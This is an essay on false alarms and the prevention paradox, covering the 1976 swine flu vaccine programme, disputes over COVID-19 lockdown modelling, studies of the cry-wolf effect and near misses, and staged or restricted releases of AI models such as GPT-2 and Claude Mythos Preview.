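On 5 January 1976, training resumed after the holidays at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. The weather was bitterly cold, the reception centre was crowded, and recruits soon fell ill in large numbers. Many had that winter's ordinary flu, a strain called A/Victoria. But laboratories found a swine flu virus in samples from five soldiers, one of whom had died. The virus resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic. Harvey Fineberg, a physician who later investigated the affair for the government, told WNYC Studios that the soldier who died had left his sick bed for a forced march and collapsed.

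Gaydos, Top and colleagues (2006), in *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976*, describe how army doctors measured the outbreak. The doctors tested blood stored for another study and found eight more hospital patients who had caught the swine flu virus, making 13 in all. They also tested a wider sample of recruits for antibodies and estimated that there had been about 230 infections. The patients they interviewed had not been near pigs, so the virus was passing from person to person.

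The virus then disappeared, and the last known patient went into hospital on 9 February. Doctors took blood from 39 new recruits in late February and again five weeks later, and none had caught the virus in between. Beyond the base, health officials confirmed 301 cases of A/Victoria that winter but never isolated the swine virus. Gaydos and colleagues can only speculate about why it died out, but the army kept recruits apart from other people, many older people had antibodies from earlier flu, and A/Victoria may have crowded out a virus that spread less easily.

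### Forty-five million injections

The committee that advised the US government on vaccines met on 10 March. According to *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment*, there was no evidence at that point that a pandemic would or would not occur. The committee recommended vaccinating the population because people under 50 had no antibodies to the virus and, for once, there was time to make a vaccine before the next flu season. One member wanted to make the vaccine but store it.

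Manufacturers also needed roosters, because they grew flu vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs. They had just finished the next winter's supply and were about to slaughter the roosters as usual, after which they could not have resumed production for several months.

David Sencer, the director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), recommended buying enough vaccine for everyone. According to the memo that set out the options for the health secretary, the government "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". President Gerald Ford agreed, and announced the programme alongside Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, the rival inventors of the polio vaccines.

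In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, Sencer and Millar (2006) recall that the manufacturers refused to release the vaccine until the government agreed to cover claims for side effects, which made many people think something was wrong with it. Soon after the injections began, three elderly people who had visited the same clinic died. Investigators found no link to the vaccine, but the press coverage was frantic. Even so, the programme vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks.

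Then doctors began reporting Guillain-Barré syndrome among vaccinated people. In this condition the immune system attacks the nerves, often causing paralysis and sometimes death. Some people develop it every year for other reasons, so epidemiologists had to work out whether there were more cases than usual, and most concluded that there were. The usual later estimate is about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 450 among 45 million. Officials suspended the programme on 16 December.

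Sencer and Millar say that this risk would have looked tiny if the flu had been spreading, and they are probably right. To use invented numbers, if the flu had infected a quarter of those 45 million people and killed one in a thousand of those infected, about 11,000 would have died. But the flu did not spread, so the vaccinations had no benefit to weigh against the 450 or so cases.

### Why the vaccine gets no credit

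The virus disappeared in February, more than seven months before the vaccinations began in October. It did not spread during that time, although nobody outside a few trials had been vaccinated. By December about four in five Americans were still unvaccinated, and most other countries had run no mass campaign, yet nobody found the virus spreading among unvaccinated people.

Vaccinating a fifth of a population can stop a virus only if it was barely spreading. If each patient would have infected 1.25 others, making one person in five immune reduces that to 1.25 × 0.8 = 1, and the epidemic stops growing. So the vaccine might have held back such a virus in December, but it can't explain why the virus didn't spread the previous spring and summer, before vaccinations began. The warning was therefore a false alarm in the strict sense.

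It is fairer to criticize the officials for learning too little from the months after March than for acting in March. When no precaution is in place, a quiet period is evidence against a pandemic. The evidence wasn't conclusive, because the 1918 pandemic had also seemed to pause between an outbreak at an army base in spring and its wide spread in late summer, as Sencer and Millar point out. But suppose an official had put the chance of a pandemic at 10% in March, and thought that a real pandemic virus had a 30% chance of going undetected until October. By October, the official's estimate should have fallen to about 3%.

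With a 3% chance of a pandemic, a $137 million programme could still be worth the money if it would prevent one costing more than about $4 billion. But the government could have kept much of that protection by storing the vaccine until the virus reappeared.

Califano, who became health secretary in 1977, dismissed Sencer and commissioned Fineberg and the political scientist Richard Neustadt to study what had gone wrong. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) criticised officials for being too confident on thin evidence and for deciding more in March than they had to. The vaccine was grown in eggs that roosters had to fertilise, so officials had to decide quickly whether to produce it, but they could have waited to decide whether to inject it. They had also failed to settle in advance what evidence would make them reconsider, so nothing forced them to do so when the summer passed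 without a swine flu outbreak.

Defenders of immediate vaccination argue that flu might have spread faster than health workers could inject people. The programme's pace lends this some support, since at 4.5 million people a week, vaccinating the whole country would have taken almost a year. In *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*, the virologist Edwin Kilbourne still defended his opposition to stockpiling, though he had predicted a pandemic in the *New York Times* that February and had a reputation to protect. Sencer and Millar are less certain, and concede that the decision to start vaccinating on the evidence from Fort Dix deserves "serious question and debate".

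### Empty hospitals in Germany

Nobody can dismiss the coronavirus of 2020 in the same way, because it was already killing people in several countries when European governments closed schools and shops, and it went on killing people afterwards. But the harm was very uneven, and where it was low, some people decided there had been little to fear.

Germany was one of those places. Christian Drosten, who headed virology at the Charité hospital in Berlin, had become the country's best-known expert through a podcast that more than a million people regularly downloaded. The Pulitzer Center's *How the Pandemic Made This Virologist an Unlikely Cult Figure* (2020) reports that Germany was widely seen as a success in April, while Drosten was getting death threats from people who blamed him for the shutdown. In the interview that helped spread the newer meaning of "prevention paradox", he said people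 were now claiming Germany had overreacted. The paradox kept him awake at night, according to a notice from the Deutscher Präventionstag, a German congress on prevention.

Hospitals postponed routine operations to free beds, so they were bound to look quiet if the restrictions worked, however dangerous the virus was. Heilpraxisnet's *Leere Krankenhäuser trotz Pandemie* reports that some viewers took videos of people walking around quiet hospitals as evidence that there was no pandemic.

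In September, Drosten told the World Health Summit that Germany had done nothing better than other countries, and that "it just acted earlier". Timing matters so much because early epidemics grow by multiplication. According to Contreras and colleagues, if each patient infects *R* others, a delay of *k* rounds of infection makes an outbreak about *R*^*k* times as large. With *R* at 3, a country that acts three rounds late, or roughly two weeks, faces 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times as many infections. The need to act will then be far more visible there than in a country that acted in time.

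Drosten warned in April that Germany might be "gambling away the advantage" as shoppers returned to the malls. The disaster he feared did not come that spring or summer. By the end of August Germany had recorded about 9,300 deaths from COVID-19. Six months later the total was about 70,000, and anyone who had judged the virus's danger by the quiet spring had badly underestimated it.

### Three million deaths averted

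The most famous estimate of what the restrictions prevented came from Imperial College London. In *Lockdown and school closures in Europe may have prevented 3.1m deaths*, Seth Flaxman said that the measures had saved about 3.1 million lives in 11 European countries by early May 2020, with a published range of 2.8 to 3.5 million.

The team worked backwards from deaths, because many infections went uncounted. Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the number of infections and the impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions*, describe a model that combines the share of infected people who die with the delay between infection and death, typically about three weeks. From these it estimates how many people must have caught the virus on each earlier day, and how fast it was spreading. The main part of the equation for the speed of spread, slightly simplified, is

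*R* now = *R* at the start × e^−(*a*₁*I*₁ + *a*₂*I*₂ + …)

Each *I* stands for one measure, such as closing schools or banning public events, and is 0 before the measure begins and 1 afterwards. Each *a* is the strength of that measure, and the team used a computer to find the strengths that best reproduce the deaths. They found that lockdown cut *R* by about 81%, which corresponds to an *a* of 1.66. If each patient had been infecting 3.8 people, lockdown alone would have cut that to about 0.7, and the epidemic would have started to shrink.

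To estimate the deaths averted, the team then set every *I* to 0 and let the simulated epidemic run.

That last step makes 3.1 million a doubtful estimate of what would have happened. If about 1% of infected people die, 3.1 million deaths require about 310 million infections. The countries had about 375 million inhabitants, so more than four in five would have had to catch the virus by early May. It is hard to believe that so many people would have carried on with ordinary life while hospitals overflowed and their neighbours died. The simulation of a world without an ozone treaty has the same weakness.

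In *The coronavirus response*, the sociologist Ray Pawson (2020) criticizes epidemic models of this kind more broadly. In these models, each measure produces a fixed response, whereas real people comply, resist, learn and get tired. A model that leaves this out can exaggerate the danger of doing nothing, but also how well a measure will work after several months.

### Whether lockdown did it

A second dispute is about which measures slowed the spread. Kuhbandner and Homburg (2020), in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, accused the Imperial team of circular reasoning. In the team's model, the speed of spread could change only on dates when a government introduced a measure. If people had gradually started staying at home voluntarily, the model could not have shown this and would have attributed the fall to the measure closest in time.

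This objection is right about the method. Flaxman and his colleagues had said openly in March that they assumed people would respond to measures immediately rather than change their behaviour gradually.

Sweden shows the problem clearly, because it never had a general lockdown and the virus slowed there too. The model's full equation has an extra term that lets the last measure in each country have a stronger or weaker effect than elsewhere. That measure was lockdown in ten countries but a ban on public events in Sweden. The model therefore attributed almost all of Sweden's slowdown to the ban, although the same kind of ban had seemed to do very little in the other ten. Kristian Soltesz, a researcher at Lund University who examined the model with colleagues, thought this almost too good to be true. He objected that the model couldn't show how well individual measures worked, though he added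 in Lund University's *Three reasons why mathematical models failed to predict the spread* that they may well have worked.

Kuhbandner and Homburg went much further and called the British lockdown superfluous and ineffective. They reasoned that a lockdown on 23 March could not have affected deaths until about 15 April, 23 days later. By then deaths had already gone from rising by 54% a day to falling by 3% a day.

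Some of that fall must have come from changes before the lockdown, which is evidence against crediting the legal order with nearly all of it. But 23 days is only the typical delay between infection and death. Some people die much sooner, so a lockdown would affect the death curve gradually from early April, without a sudden break in the middle of the month. The British government had also advised people to avoid social contact from 16 March. If that advice worked, an early fall would be expected.

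Kuhbandner and Homburg also suggested that the virus may have slowed because it was running out of people to infect. That is very unlikely. According to a Johns Hopkins review of the study, the Imperial team estimated that only 3.2% to 4% of people in the 11 countries had caught it by 4 May. A national blood survey in Spain that spring found about 5%. If 5% of the population is immune, an *R* of 3.8 falls to about 3.6, and the epidemic keeps growing rapidly. So people must have changed their behaviour, whether because of the law, official advice or fear.

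Those causes are hard to separate because they arrived together. In the model of Britain, all the measures began between 14 and 23 March, while the deaths that might reveal their effects were spread over several weeks. Mader and Rüttenauer (2022), in *The Effects of Non-pharmaceutical Interventions on COVID-19 Mortality*, note that governments acted at such similar times in the first wave that the effects of their measures are hard to identify. They compared 169 countries over a longer period and found no consistent fall in deaths from any of ten measures, though the same method did detect the benefit of vaccines. But governments often tightened the rules because deaths were about to rise, which can hide a real benefit. Stokes, Turner and colleagues (2022), in *The relative effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on wave one Covid-19 mortality*, consider it proven that such measures reduce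 transmission in general, but do not consider it proven how much each one reduces deaths.

### A dangerous virus and an avoidable lockdown

The danger of the virus does not prove that the lockdown was necessary, and doubts about the lockdown are not grounds for doubting the danger, though both inferences are easy to make. The virus could have been deadly enough to require a large fall in social contact even if people could have achieved that fall without a legal order to stay at home.

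Contreras and colleagues explain why different sets of measures can control an epidemic equally well. Suppose a city has two equally risky kinds of gathering. Banning one halves the infections, but halving attendance at both cuts them to a quarter, because half as many infected people arrive and each meets half as many people who can catch the virus. Measures also overlap. When schools close, many parents have to stay at home, so an order to work from home adds less than it would alone. A lockdown can therefore look very effective even if other measures could have made it unnecessary.

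Sweden's epidemic began to decline without a lockdown, which makes it the obvious evidence that a country could avoid one. As Kuhbandner and Homburg note, Sweden had fewer deaths per head than Belgium, Italy, Spain or Britain, but it had several times as many as Norway, Denmark or Finland, which resemble it more closely. Swedes had also changed their behaviour a great deal, so Sweden is poor evidence of what the virus would have done if nobody had reacted.

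The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, published in November 2025, rejects the criticism that the UK's governments were wrong to impose the lockdown of 23 March 2020. But it also says that if they had introduced restrictions sooner, the lockdown "might have been shorter or not necessary at all". The inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, said in her statement on the *Module 2 Report* that the governments had "no choice by then" because of their own failures.

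So a lockdown, or something close to it, was probably needed by 23 March, but milder measures might have been enough in early March. The inquiry saw a similar pattern in the autumn, when Scotland quickly imposed strict local measures and avoided a nationwide lockdown, while England started with weak restrictions and had to lock down again on 5 November.

The inquiry also estimated that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July 2020, or 48% of deaths in the first wave. That implies roughly 48,000 deaths in the actual wave and 25,000 with the earlier lockdown. If deaths rise in proportion to the number of people infected when a lockdown begins, that number must have about doubled during the extra week. It had recently been doubling every few days, so the advice of 16 March may have slowed the spread.

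Critics attacked this figure too. GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* reports that Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two Oxford academics, accused the inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as historical fact. Their objection to the wording is fair, since no one can observe those 23,000 survivors. The modelling also came from Imperial College, so it doesn't independently confirm the earlier work there. Still, the estimate deserves more confidence than the 3.1 million, because moving a lockdown by one week departs much less from what happened than assuming that nobody ever reacted. But BBC News' *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* points out that the inquiry did not claim a lower total for the whole pandemic, in which 227,000 people died in Britain. Some of those who survived the first wave might have died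 in a later one.

If the government had followed the inquiry's advice, the case for acting would have looked weaker afterwards. Critics would have argued about a lockdown during an epidemic that killed half as many people, or about milder restrictions during one that never seemed to spread widely.

### The effect on later warnings

Little measured evidence shows that either episode made people less willing to believe the next health warning. A summary of Neustadt and Fineberg's study lists a "progressive loss of credibility for public health authorities" among the results of the 1976 programme, but this is the judgement of two careful investigators rather than a survey of trust before and after. Even if trust did fall, the absence of a pandemic may not have been the main reason. People had also heard about paralysed patients and manufacturers who wouldn't accept liability for their vaccine.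 Newspapers had reported the cost as $1.9 billion, almost fourteen times the true figure, because Congress had funded the programme through a larger bill.

The false alarm did interfere more directly with protection against a real disease. The December suspension covered flu vaccines in general, including the one against A/Victoria, the strain that had actually been making people ill. Elderly and other high-risk people could not get it until Califano let those vaccinations resume on 7 February, when much of the winter was over.

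For 2020, the UK inquiry blames the loss of public confidence on alleged rule-breaking by ministers and advisers, and on confusion between advice and law. Neither explanation involves a belief that the danger had been invented. Britain is also a poor place to look for a cry-wolf effect, since tens of thousands of people had died in the first wave. Germany would be a better place because it had relatively few deaths in the spring and many in the winter. But cold weather, tiredness with the rules and a more contagious variant all arrived in the same few months, which makes a cry-wolf effect hard to isolate there. To isolate it, researchers would have to give similar people the same warning, let the harm reach only some of them, and then warn them all again.

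## Experiments and field studies on warnings that come to nothing

Psychologists can study false alarms in a laboratory if the threatened harm is no worse than an electric shock or the loss of pretend money. Participants respond less to a warning after earlier ones came to nothing, though sometimes only slightly less. Field studies of real storms have had mixed results. Very few researchers have tested the prevention paradox itself.

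### Cancelled shocks and salted roads

The Israeli psychologist Shlomo Breznitz did the early laboratory work and published it in 1984 as *Cry Wolf*. He told volunteers to expect an electric shock, cancelled it, and then threatened them with another. Measures such as heart rate indicated less fear the second time. But the volunteers could do little about the shock, so their reduced fear doesn't show that they would ignore a siren.

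In LeClerc and Joslyn's *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), university students played the manager of a road maintenance company over 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000, and leaving them unsalted on a freezing night brought a $5,000 penalty. Each night a computer program advised them whether to salt. For one group, it recommended salt whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%, the break-even point, since a 20% chance of a $5,000 penalty has an expected cost of $1,000. It recommended salt 45 times, and 29 of these (64%) were false alarms. For another group, the program was more cautious and recommended salt 56 times, with 38 false alarms (68%).

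The students who got the nine extra false alarms were less likely to follow the advice, trusted it less and made poorer decisions, according to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*. The effect was moderate.

A student who obeyed all 56 recommendations would have spent $56,000 on salt and avoided 18 penalties worth $90,000, a gain of $34,000 over never salting. For the other group, the gain would have been $35,000. The two sets of advice were therefore almost equally valuable, and both were well worth following even though most of the warnings were false. The experiment's main weakness is that the participants were students using pretend money. The second group also got more advice to salt, so they may simply have tired of it.

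*False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023) reports a larger experiment, with 2,000 people in the UK. In each of ten imaginary seasons, players had 500 points, which they would lose if the weather turned extreme. They saw a forecast and said how many points they would offer for protection. For a third of the players, the forecasts exaggerated the danger so often that 48% of the first nine seasons brought a false alarm, compared with 13% for players with accurate forecasts. In the tenth season, everybody got an accurate forecast. Among players who received a warning that season, those with an accurate history offered 330 points on average, and those with many false alarms offered 305.

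That is a fall of 8%, which is small given how much less reliable the exaggerated warnings were. Extreme weather followed about 72% of warnings from the accurate system and only 43% of warnings from the exaggerating one. A player who knew those rates and wanted to break even would offer 360 points in the first case and 215 in the second. By that standard, offers should have fallen by about 145 points, but they fell by 25. On these numbers, the players lost too little faith in the warnings, though they had only nine seasons to learn from and the screen still showed them a high probability. The experiment's main weakness is its low stakes, since nobody could lose more than £5 and the game took about ten minutes.

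Warning people less often doesn't solve the problem, because more of the harm then comes without warning. Hembach-Stunden and her colleagues note that when LeClerc and Joslyn reduced false alarms in this way, compliance fell. The version of the program that recommended salting least often failed to recommend it on 11 of the 18 freezing nights.

### What people do about tornado warnings

Roughly three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, so if the cry-wolf effect is strong in real life, it should show up in tornado casualties. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, looked for it in data on tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Where the local false alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, a fairly ordinary difference between areas, a comparable tornado would be expected to kill 12% to 29% more people and injure 14% to 32% more.

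Those are large effects, but Simmons and Sutter had no data on whether people took shelter. Places with many false alarms may also differ from other places in ways their statistics didn't capture.

In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) telephoned 804 residents within about a month of 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings. For every ten percentage points added to a county's actual false alarm rate, the odds that a resident had taken any protective action were about 18% lower. The study's weakness is its sample, because the response rate was 11% and 31% of participants were over 65, compared with 13% of people in those counties.

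*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports the result that is hardest to reconcile with the cry-wolf effect. In an online survey of about 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States, where tornadoes kill the most people, a county's actual false-alarm rate did not predict whether residents had acted on a tornado warning.

| Study | Result where the actual false alarm rate was higher | Result where people believed the rate was higher |
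|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | More deaths and injuries | Not measured |
| Trainor and colleagues | Less protective action | No clear difference |
| Lim and colleagues | No clear difference | Slightly more protective action |

The two columns differ because people know very little about the actual false alarm rate. Respondents in Lim's survey estimated it at 39% on average, while the true figure for their counties was about 87%, and their estimates had almost no correlation with the actual rates. In Trainor's survey, 65% of people rated the frequency of false alarms at one or two out of ten.

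Residents can reasonably disagree with the official record about whether a warning was a false alarm. A warning is officially correct if there is a tornado at the far end of the county, even though a resident 20 miles away sees only rain. It is officially false if a violent storm takes the roof off a barn but never produces a tornado, though the barn's owner may think the warning was a very good one. Trainor and his colleagues also found that people who trusted their local forecasters thought false alarms were rarer.

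It is harder to explain how people could respond to a rate they don't know. Perhaps experience makes them slower to take shelter even if they couldn't tell an interviewer the rate. Or perhaps the counties with more false alarms share some other trait that affects how people respond. Trainor and his colleagues urged "significant caution" about their own result.

Lim's null result isn't conclusive either. The average county had only about a dozen warnings in the five years the survey used, so one tornado more or less would change its false alarm rate by eight percentage points. About 30% of the people surveyed lived in counties where every warning had been false, which left little variation to study. The odd finding that people who believed there were more false alarms were *more* likely to act may have cause and effect reversed, since someone who goes to the cellar every time has more occasions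 to notice that nothing came.

LeClerc and Joslyn reported a cry-wolf effect in their experiment, where raising the number of false alarms reduced compliance. Lim and colleagues list the same experiment as evidence against such an effect, because lowering the number didn't improve compliance.

In July 1996, people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. Less than two months later, Hurricane Fran threatened them. The geographers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied how they responded. According to Robin Dillon, a risk researcher at Georgetown University, the wasted evacuation played only a minor role in people's decisions about Fran. The study covers only one pair of storms, but it looks at real decisions by people who had recently evacuated for a false alarm.

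### "It did not happen" and "it almost happened"

Bertha was both a false alarm and a near miss for South Carolina. In *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (2011), Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin argue that hearing about a near miss can lead people to underestimate a hazard's risk. Newswise reports that both professional risk experts and members of the public acted less protectively after a near miss.

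The follow-up, *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012), explains when this happens. Participants imagined deciding whether to evacuate for a hurricane, take a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season or keep drilling a deepwater oil well. They took more risks after reading about earlier near misses that seemed like disasters that did not occur, but became more careful when the near misses seemed like disasters that almost happened.

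The two descriptions can fit the same event, but they push people in opposite directions because they change what people count. In an invented example, a family has sat through nine storms without damage. If they count disasters, they find none in nine storms, and a tenth looks safe. But if a tree came down right beside the house in three of those storms, and each such tree had a one-in-five chance of hitting it, the family should have expected 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 hits in nine storms, or a risk of about 7% per storm. Counting only damage to the house ignores the useful evidence from the fallen trees.

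AIHA, an American association for workplace health specialists, says that a near miss can look "resilient", meaning that people did a good job of preventing the accident, or "vulnerable", meaning that only luck prevented it. Seeing a lucky escape as resilient leads to a kind of complacency that is easy to confuse with the prevention paradox. People who make this mistake accept that the danger was real but give the defences too much credit, whereas people caught in the paradox think the danger was never real and give the precaution no credit. Both groups will probably spend less on safety next time, but the first needs to know how close the accident came, and the second needs evidence of the danger.

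People's responses to near misses also vary with temperament. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a ten-question scale, developed with 298 people recruited online, that measures how readily a person sees near misses as lucky escapes. People's scores helped predict how they would respond to a fictional near miss.

The weakness of most of these studies is that the storms are imaginary. Participants can tick a box marked "evacuate" without paying for petrol and a motel or taking a day off work.

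### Judging a decision by its result

*Outcome bias* is the habit of judging a decision by how it turned out, even when luck settled the result. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey published the classic experiments in 1988. In one of them, students read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from the operation. His doctor decided to go ahead. The man recovered in one version and died in another.

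In Baron and Hershey's study, students rated a doctor's decision more highly when the patient lived, although the doctor had known the same things in both versions of the case. The outcome affected their ratings even though they agreed, when asked, that it shouldn't.

In experiments with money gambles, students judged a choice more favorably when they learned that the option not taken had turned out badly. For someone who takes a precaution, the option not taken is doing nothing. An observer who assumes that doing nothing would also have ended without harm will think the precaution was a poor decision.

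Outcome bias and the prevention paradox often occur together, but outcome bias is a mistake about whether somebody decided well, while the paradox is a mistake about whether the danger was real. The swine flu of 1976 really was a false alarm, but that alone doesn't mean it was wrong to order vaccine that March.

Baron and Hershey's experiments are limited because they gave the students all the relevant information that the doctor had. In real life the public seldom knows what an official knew, so a bad result is some evidence of a bad decision, and it isn't always a mistake to judge the decision partly by its result.

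### What voters reward

If voters mistake averted threats for false alarms, politicians will learn to neglect prevention. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested this with county results from the five US presidential elections between 1988 and 2004. They compared the vote for the president's party with the federal disaster money each county had received in the previous three years.

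Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded spending on disaster relief. Raising relief from $1 to $10 a head in a county gained the president's party about 0.8 percentage points there, and they estimated that each extra vote cost around $27,000. Spending on preparedness, such as flood defences and emergency planning, won no detectable votes. The margin of error allows for a small benefit, but no more than about 15% of the benefit from a comparable increase in relief.

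Yet the preparedness money seems to have been very well spent. Healy and Malhotra estimated that 1% more of it over two presidential terms reduced disaster damage in the next term by 0.105%. On average spending of $670 million and average damage of $47 billion, that gives

extra spending: 1% of $670 million = $6.7 million

damage avoided: 0.105% of $47 billion = about $49.4 million

return on each dollar: 49.4 ÷ 6.7 = about $7.37

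Because a levee keeps working after the next election, the estimated return on preparedness spending includes benefits in later terms, adjusted for interest and wear. It comes to about $15 for every dollar spent. Over the period studied, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million a year on preparedness.

The well-known $15 estimate is uncertain. Given the margin of error on the 0.105%, the return in a single term could be anywhere from about $1.60 to $13. The $15 estimate is also an average, so if officials had already chosen the most urgent projects, the next dollar would have bought less.

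Healy and Malhotra list people's inability to appreciate a flood that didn't happen among the possible reasons for their findings, but they had no way to test it. Another of their results counts against it as the whole explanation. Only relief paid directly to individuals, such as compensation to farmers for lost crops, won votes. Relief that paid for public work such as clearing debris won none, although anyone could see that the debris was gone. So voters may have been grateful for the payments themselves. Almost no preparedness money (0.4%) went to individuals, so nobody can tell from these data whether paying people for storm shutters would have been just as popular.

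Some evidence suggests that prevention can win support when people notice it. In the late 1990s the Federal Emergency Management Agency gave selected communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million under a well-publicised scheme called Project Impact. Relative to the previous election, the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 points better in 2000 in the counties involved than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, because the counties may have differed in other ways.

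More recent research presents voters more favourably. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, which summarises a 2022 paper by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, argues that legislators underestimate public support for preparedness. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) reports a study in which opposition came from poor information about the advantages of preparedness, not from a lack of personal experience of disasters. These findings can be consistent with the older one, since people may value preparedness when a researcher brings it up and still not think about it when they vote.

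### Telling people why nothing happened

None of these studies directly tests the prevention paradox, in which a precaution stops the harm and people then doubt the danger. Players could salt roads in LeClerc and Joslyn's game or buy protection in the British one, but neither precaution changed the weather. When the harm didn't appear, the warning had been false, and it was reasonable to trust the next one a little less.

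Researchers could easily test the paradox by giving everybody the same warning about, say, a weak dam. They would tell one group that engineers reinforced the dam and it held, and another that nobody did anything and it held, then ask both how dangerous the dam had been at the start. People told that nobody did anything have good reason to lower their estimate. If the reinforcement was strong, people told about it have almost no reason to lower theirs, so any large drop in that group would measure the paradox. Published experiments of this kind are hard to find, so the claim that people discount averted threats rests mostly on historical cases and on experiments on slightly different questions.

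Those experiments suggest that people's reactions to a quiet outcome depend heavily on how they explain it. In the near-miss studies, changing how an escape looked produced opposite reactions. LeClerc and Joslyn found that students trusted the advice more and made better decisions when it included the probability of freezing. A student who has read that the chance is 30% has less reason to feel misled if the night is mild.

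Real warnings may work the same way. The people who left South Carolina ahead of Hurricane Bertha could see on the news that the storm was real and had hit their neighbours. In Carnation, a small town in Washington State, a dam alarm has gone off repeatedly without a flood. The mayor told Nautilus that he now drives up to the evacuation site and finds that "nobody's coming up". This is only an anecdote, but people who hear a faulty alarm see no sign of a real threat that might offset their irritation.

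The cry-wolf effect is real in at least some settings. It was barely noticeable among evacuees in 1996, produced an 8% drop in the British game, and may have raised deaths by 12% to 29% in Simmons and Sutter's tornado figures, which are the least direct evidence of the three. Nearly all of these studies are about individuals deciding for themselves. In an organisation, a false alarm can change whose advice is taken seriously, as it did in Israel before October 1973. The same could happen in a company that halts an AI system over a threat that turns out not to exist.

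People may also be more forgiving than forecasters fear. In Lim's survey, 58% said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, though 44% said it would make them more critical of those warnings. The most common changes in feeling were greater relief and gratitude. Survey answers about future behaviour are weak evidence, but these give little support to the idea that people mostly feel tricked.

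The people Trainor interviewed disagreed about what a false alarm is. About 41% described a reasonable warning that turned out to be wrong, and 35% described one issued without good cause, in a few cases by lying. These definitions didn't predict who took shelter. People had to form them largely by guesswork, because the National Weather Service had no official way of telling the public that a warning had been a false alarm, or why.

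## AI warnings and precautions from 2019 to 2026

Nobody has an official way to declare an AI warning false either. The company that built a model usually decides whether it is dangerous, chooses the precaution and keeps most of the test results private. Outsiders can judge the warning later only from what the company publishes or from what people do with the model once they have access to it.

### GPT-2, withheld for nine months

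In February 2019 OpenAI, then a small research lab, announced GPT-2, a program that could write realistic paragraphs. It first released only a small version because it feared people would misuse the full one, for example to produce fake news. According to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), some AI researchers called this a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described the reaction of academics who study language software as largely negative. They said the model was nothing special and OpenAI was withholding it to get media attention.

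OpenAI then released larger versions in steps. The first GPT-2 it released had 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training. The August version had 774 million, and the full model had about 1.5 billion. In August OpenAI planned to release the full model within a few months, but said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million version could change the plan. It had named in advance some of the evidence that would make it reconsider, which American officials had failed to do with their flu vaccine in 1976.

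The full model came out on 5 November. According to Synced (2019), OpenAI had observed in the meantime that people found the model's writing convincing, that others could adapt it for misuse, and that machine-written text was hard to detect. But OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", only some discussion of using the model for spam and phishing. It admitted that it could not know about every threat.

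The absence of a wave of fake news written by GPT-2 before November 2019 is little evidence that the warning was wrong, because OpenAI was still withholding the strongest version. After that, anyone could download it, so the precaution could no longer explain the absence, and still no such wave is on record. The warning about GPT-2 itself was probably a false alarm, though it did little harm, since it delayed a research model by only nine months.

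OpenAI's broader prediction, that misuse would become more likely as such programs wrote more reliably and coherently, has held up better. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had shut down five covert influence campaigns that were using its later models, but said the models had not noticeably increased the campaigns' audiences.

OpenAI had only modest harm in mind when it warned about GPT-2, and it did release the model. Critics now tend to omit both facts and say that the company called GPT-2 too dangerous to release and was wrong. Nobody at OpenAI had suggested that GPT-2 might end civilisation, so its harmlessness is poor evidence against the fear that a far more capable system might.

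### Mythos Preview and the software it could attack

Seven years later, Anthropic held back one of its Claude models for a more specific reason. Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026, was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software and working out how to attack them. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

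Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to the model, through a programme called Project Glasswing, and set aside up to $100 million in credits for its use. The aim was for them to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model. This resembled the year 2000 repairs, except that nobody knew the deadline. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* urged policymakers to treat the model, and the trend behind it, as a national security risk.

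Restricting the model also stopped most outsiders from checking whether it deserved the restriction. The AI critic Gary Marcus, Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes a reaction that made exactly this complaint and said that the announcement "smells overhyped". Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who had made an alarming video about the model, put the chance that people had overstated its abilities at 50/50 in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*

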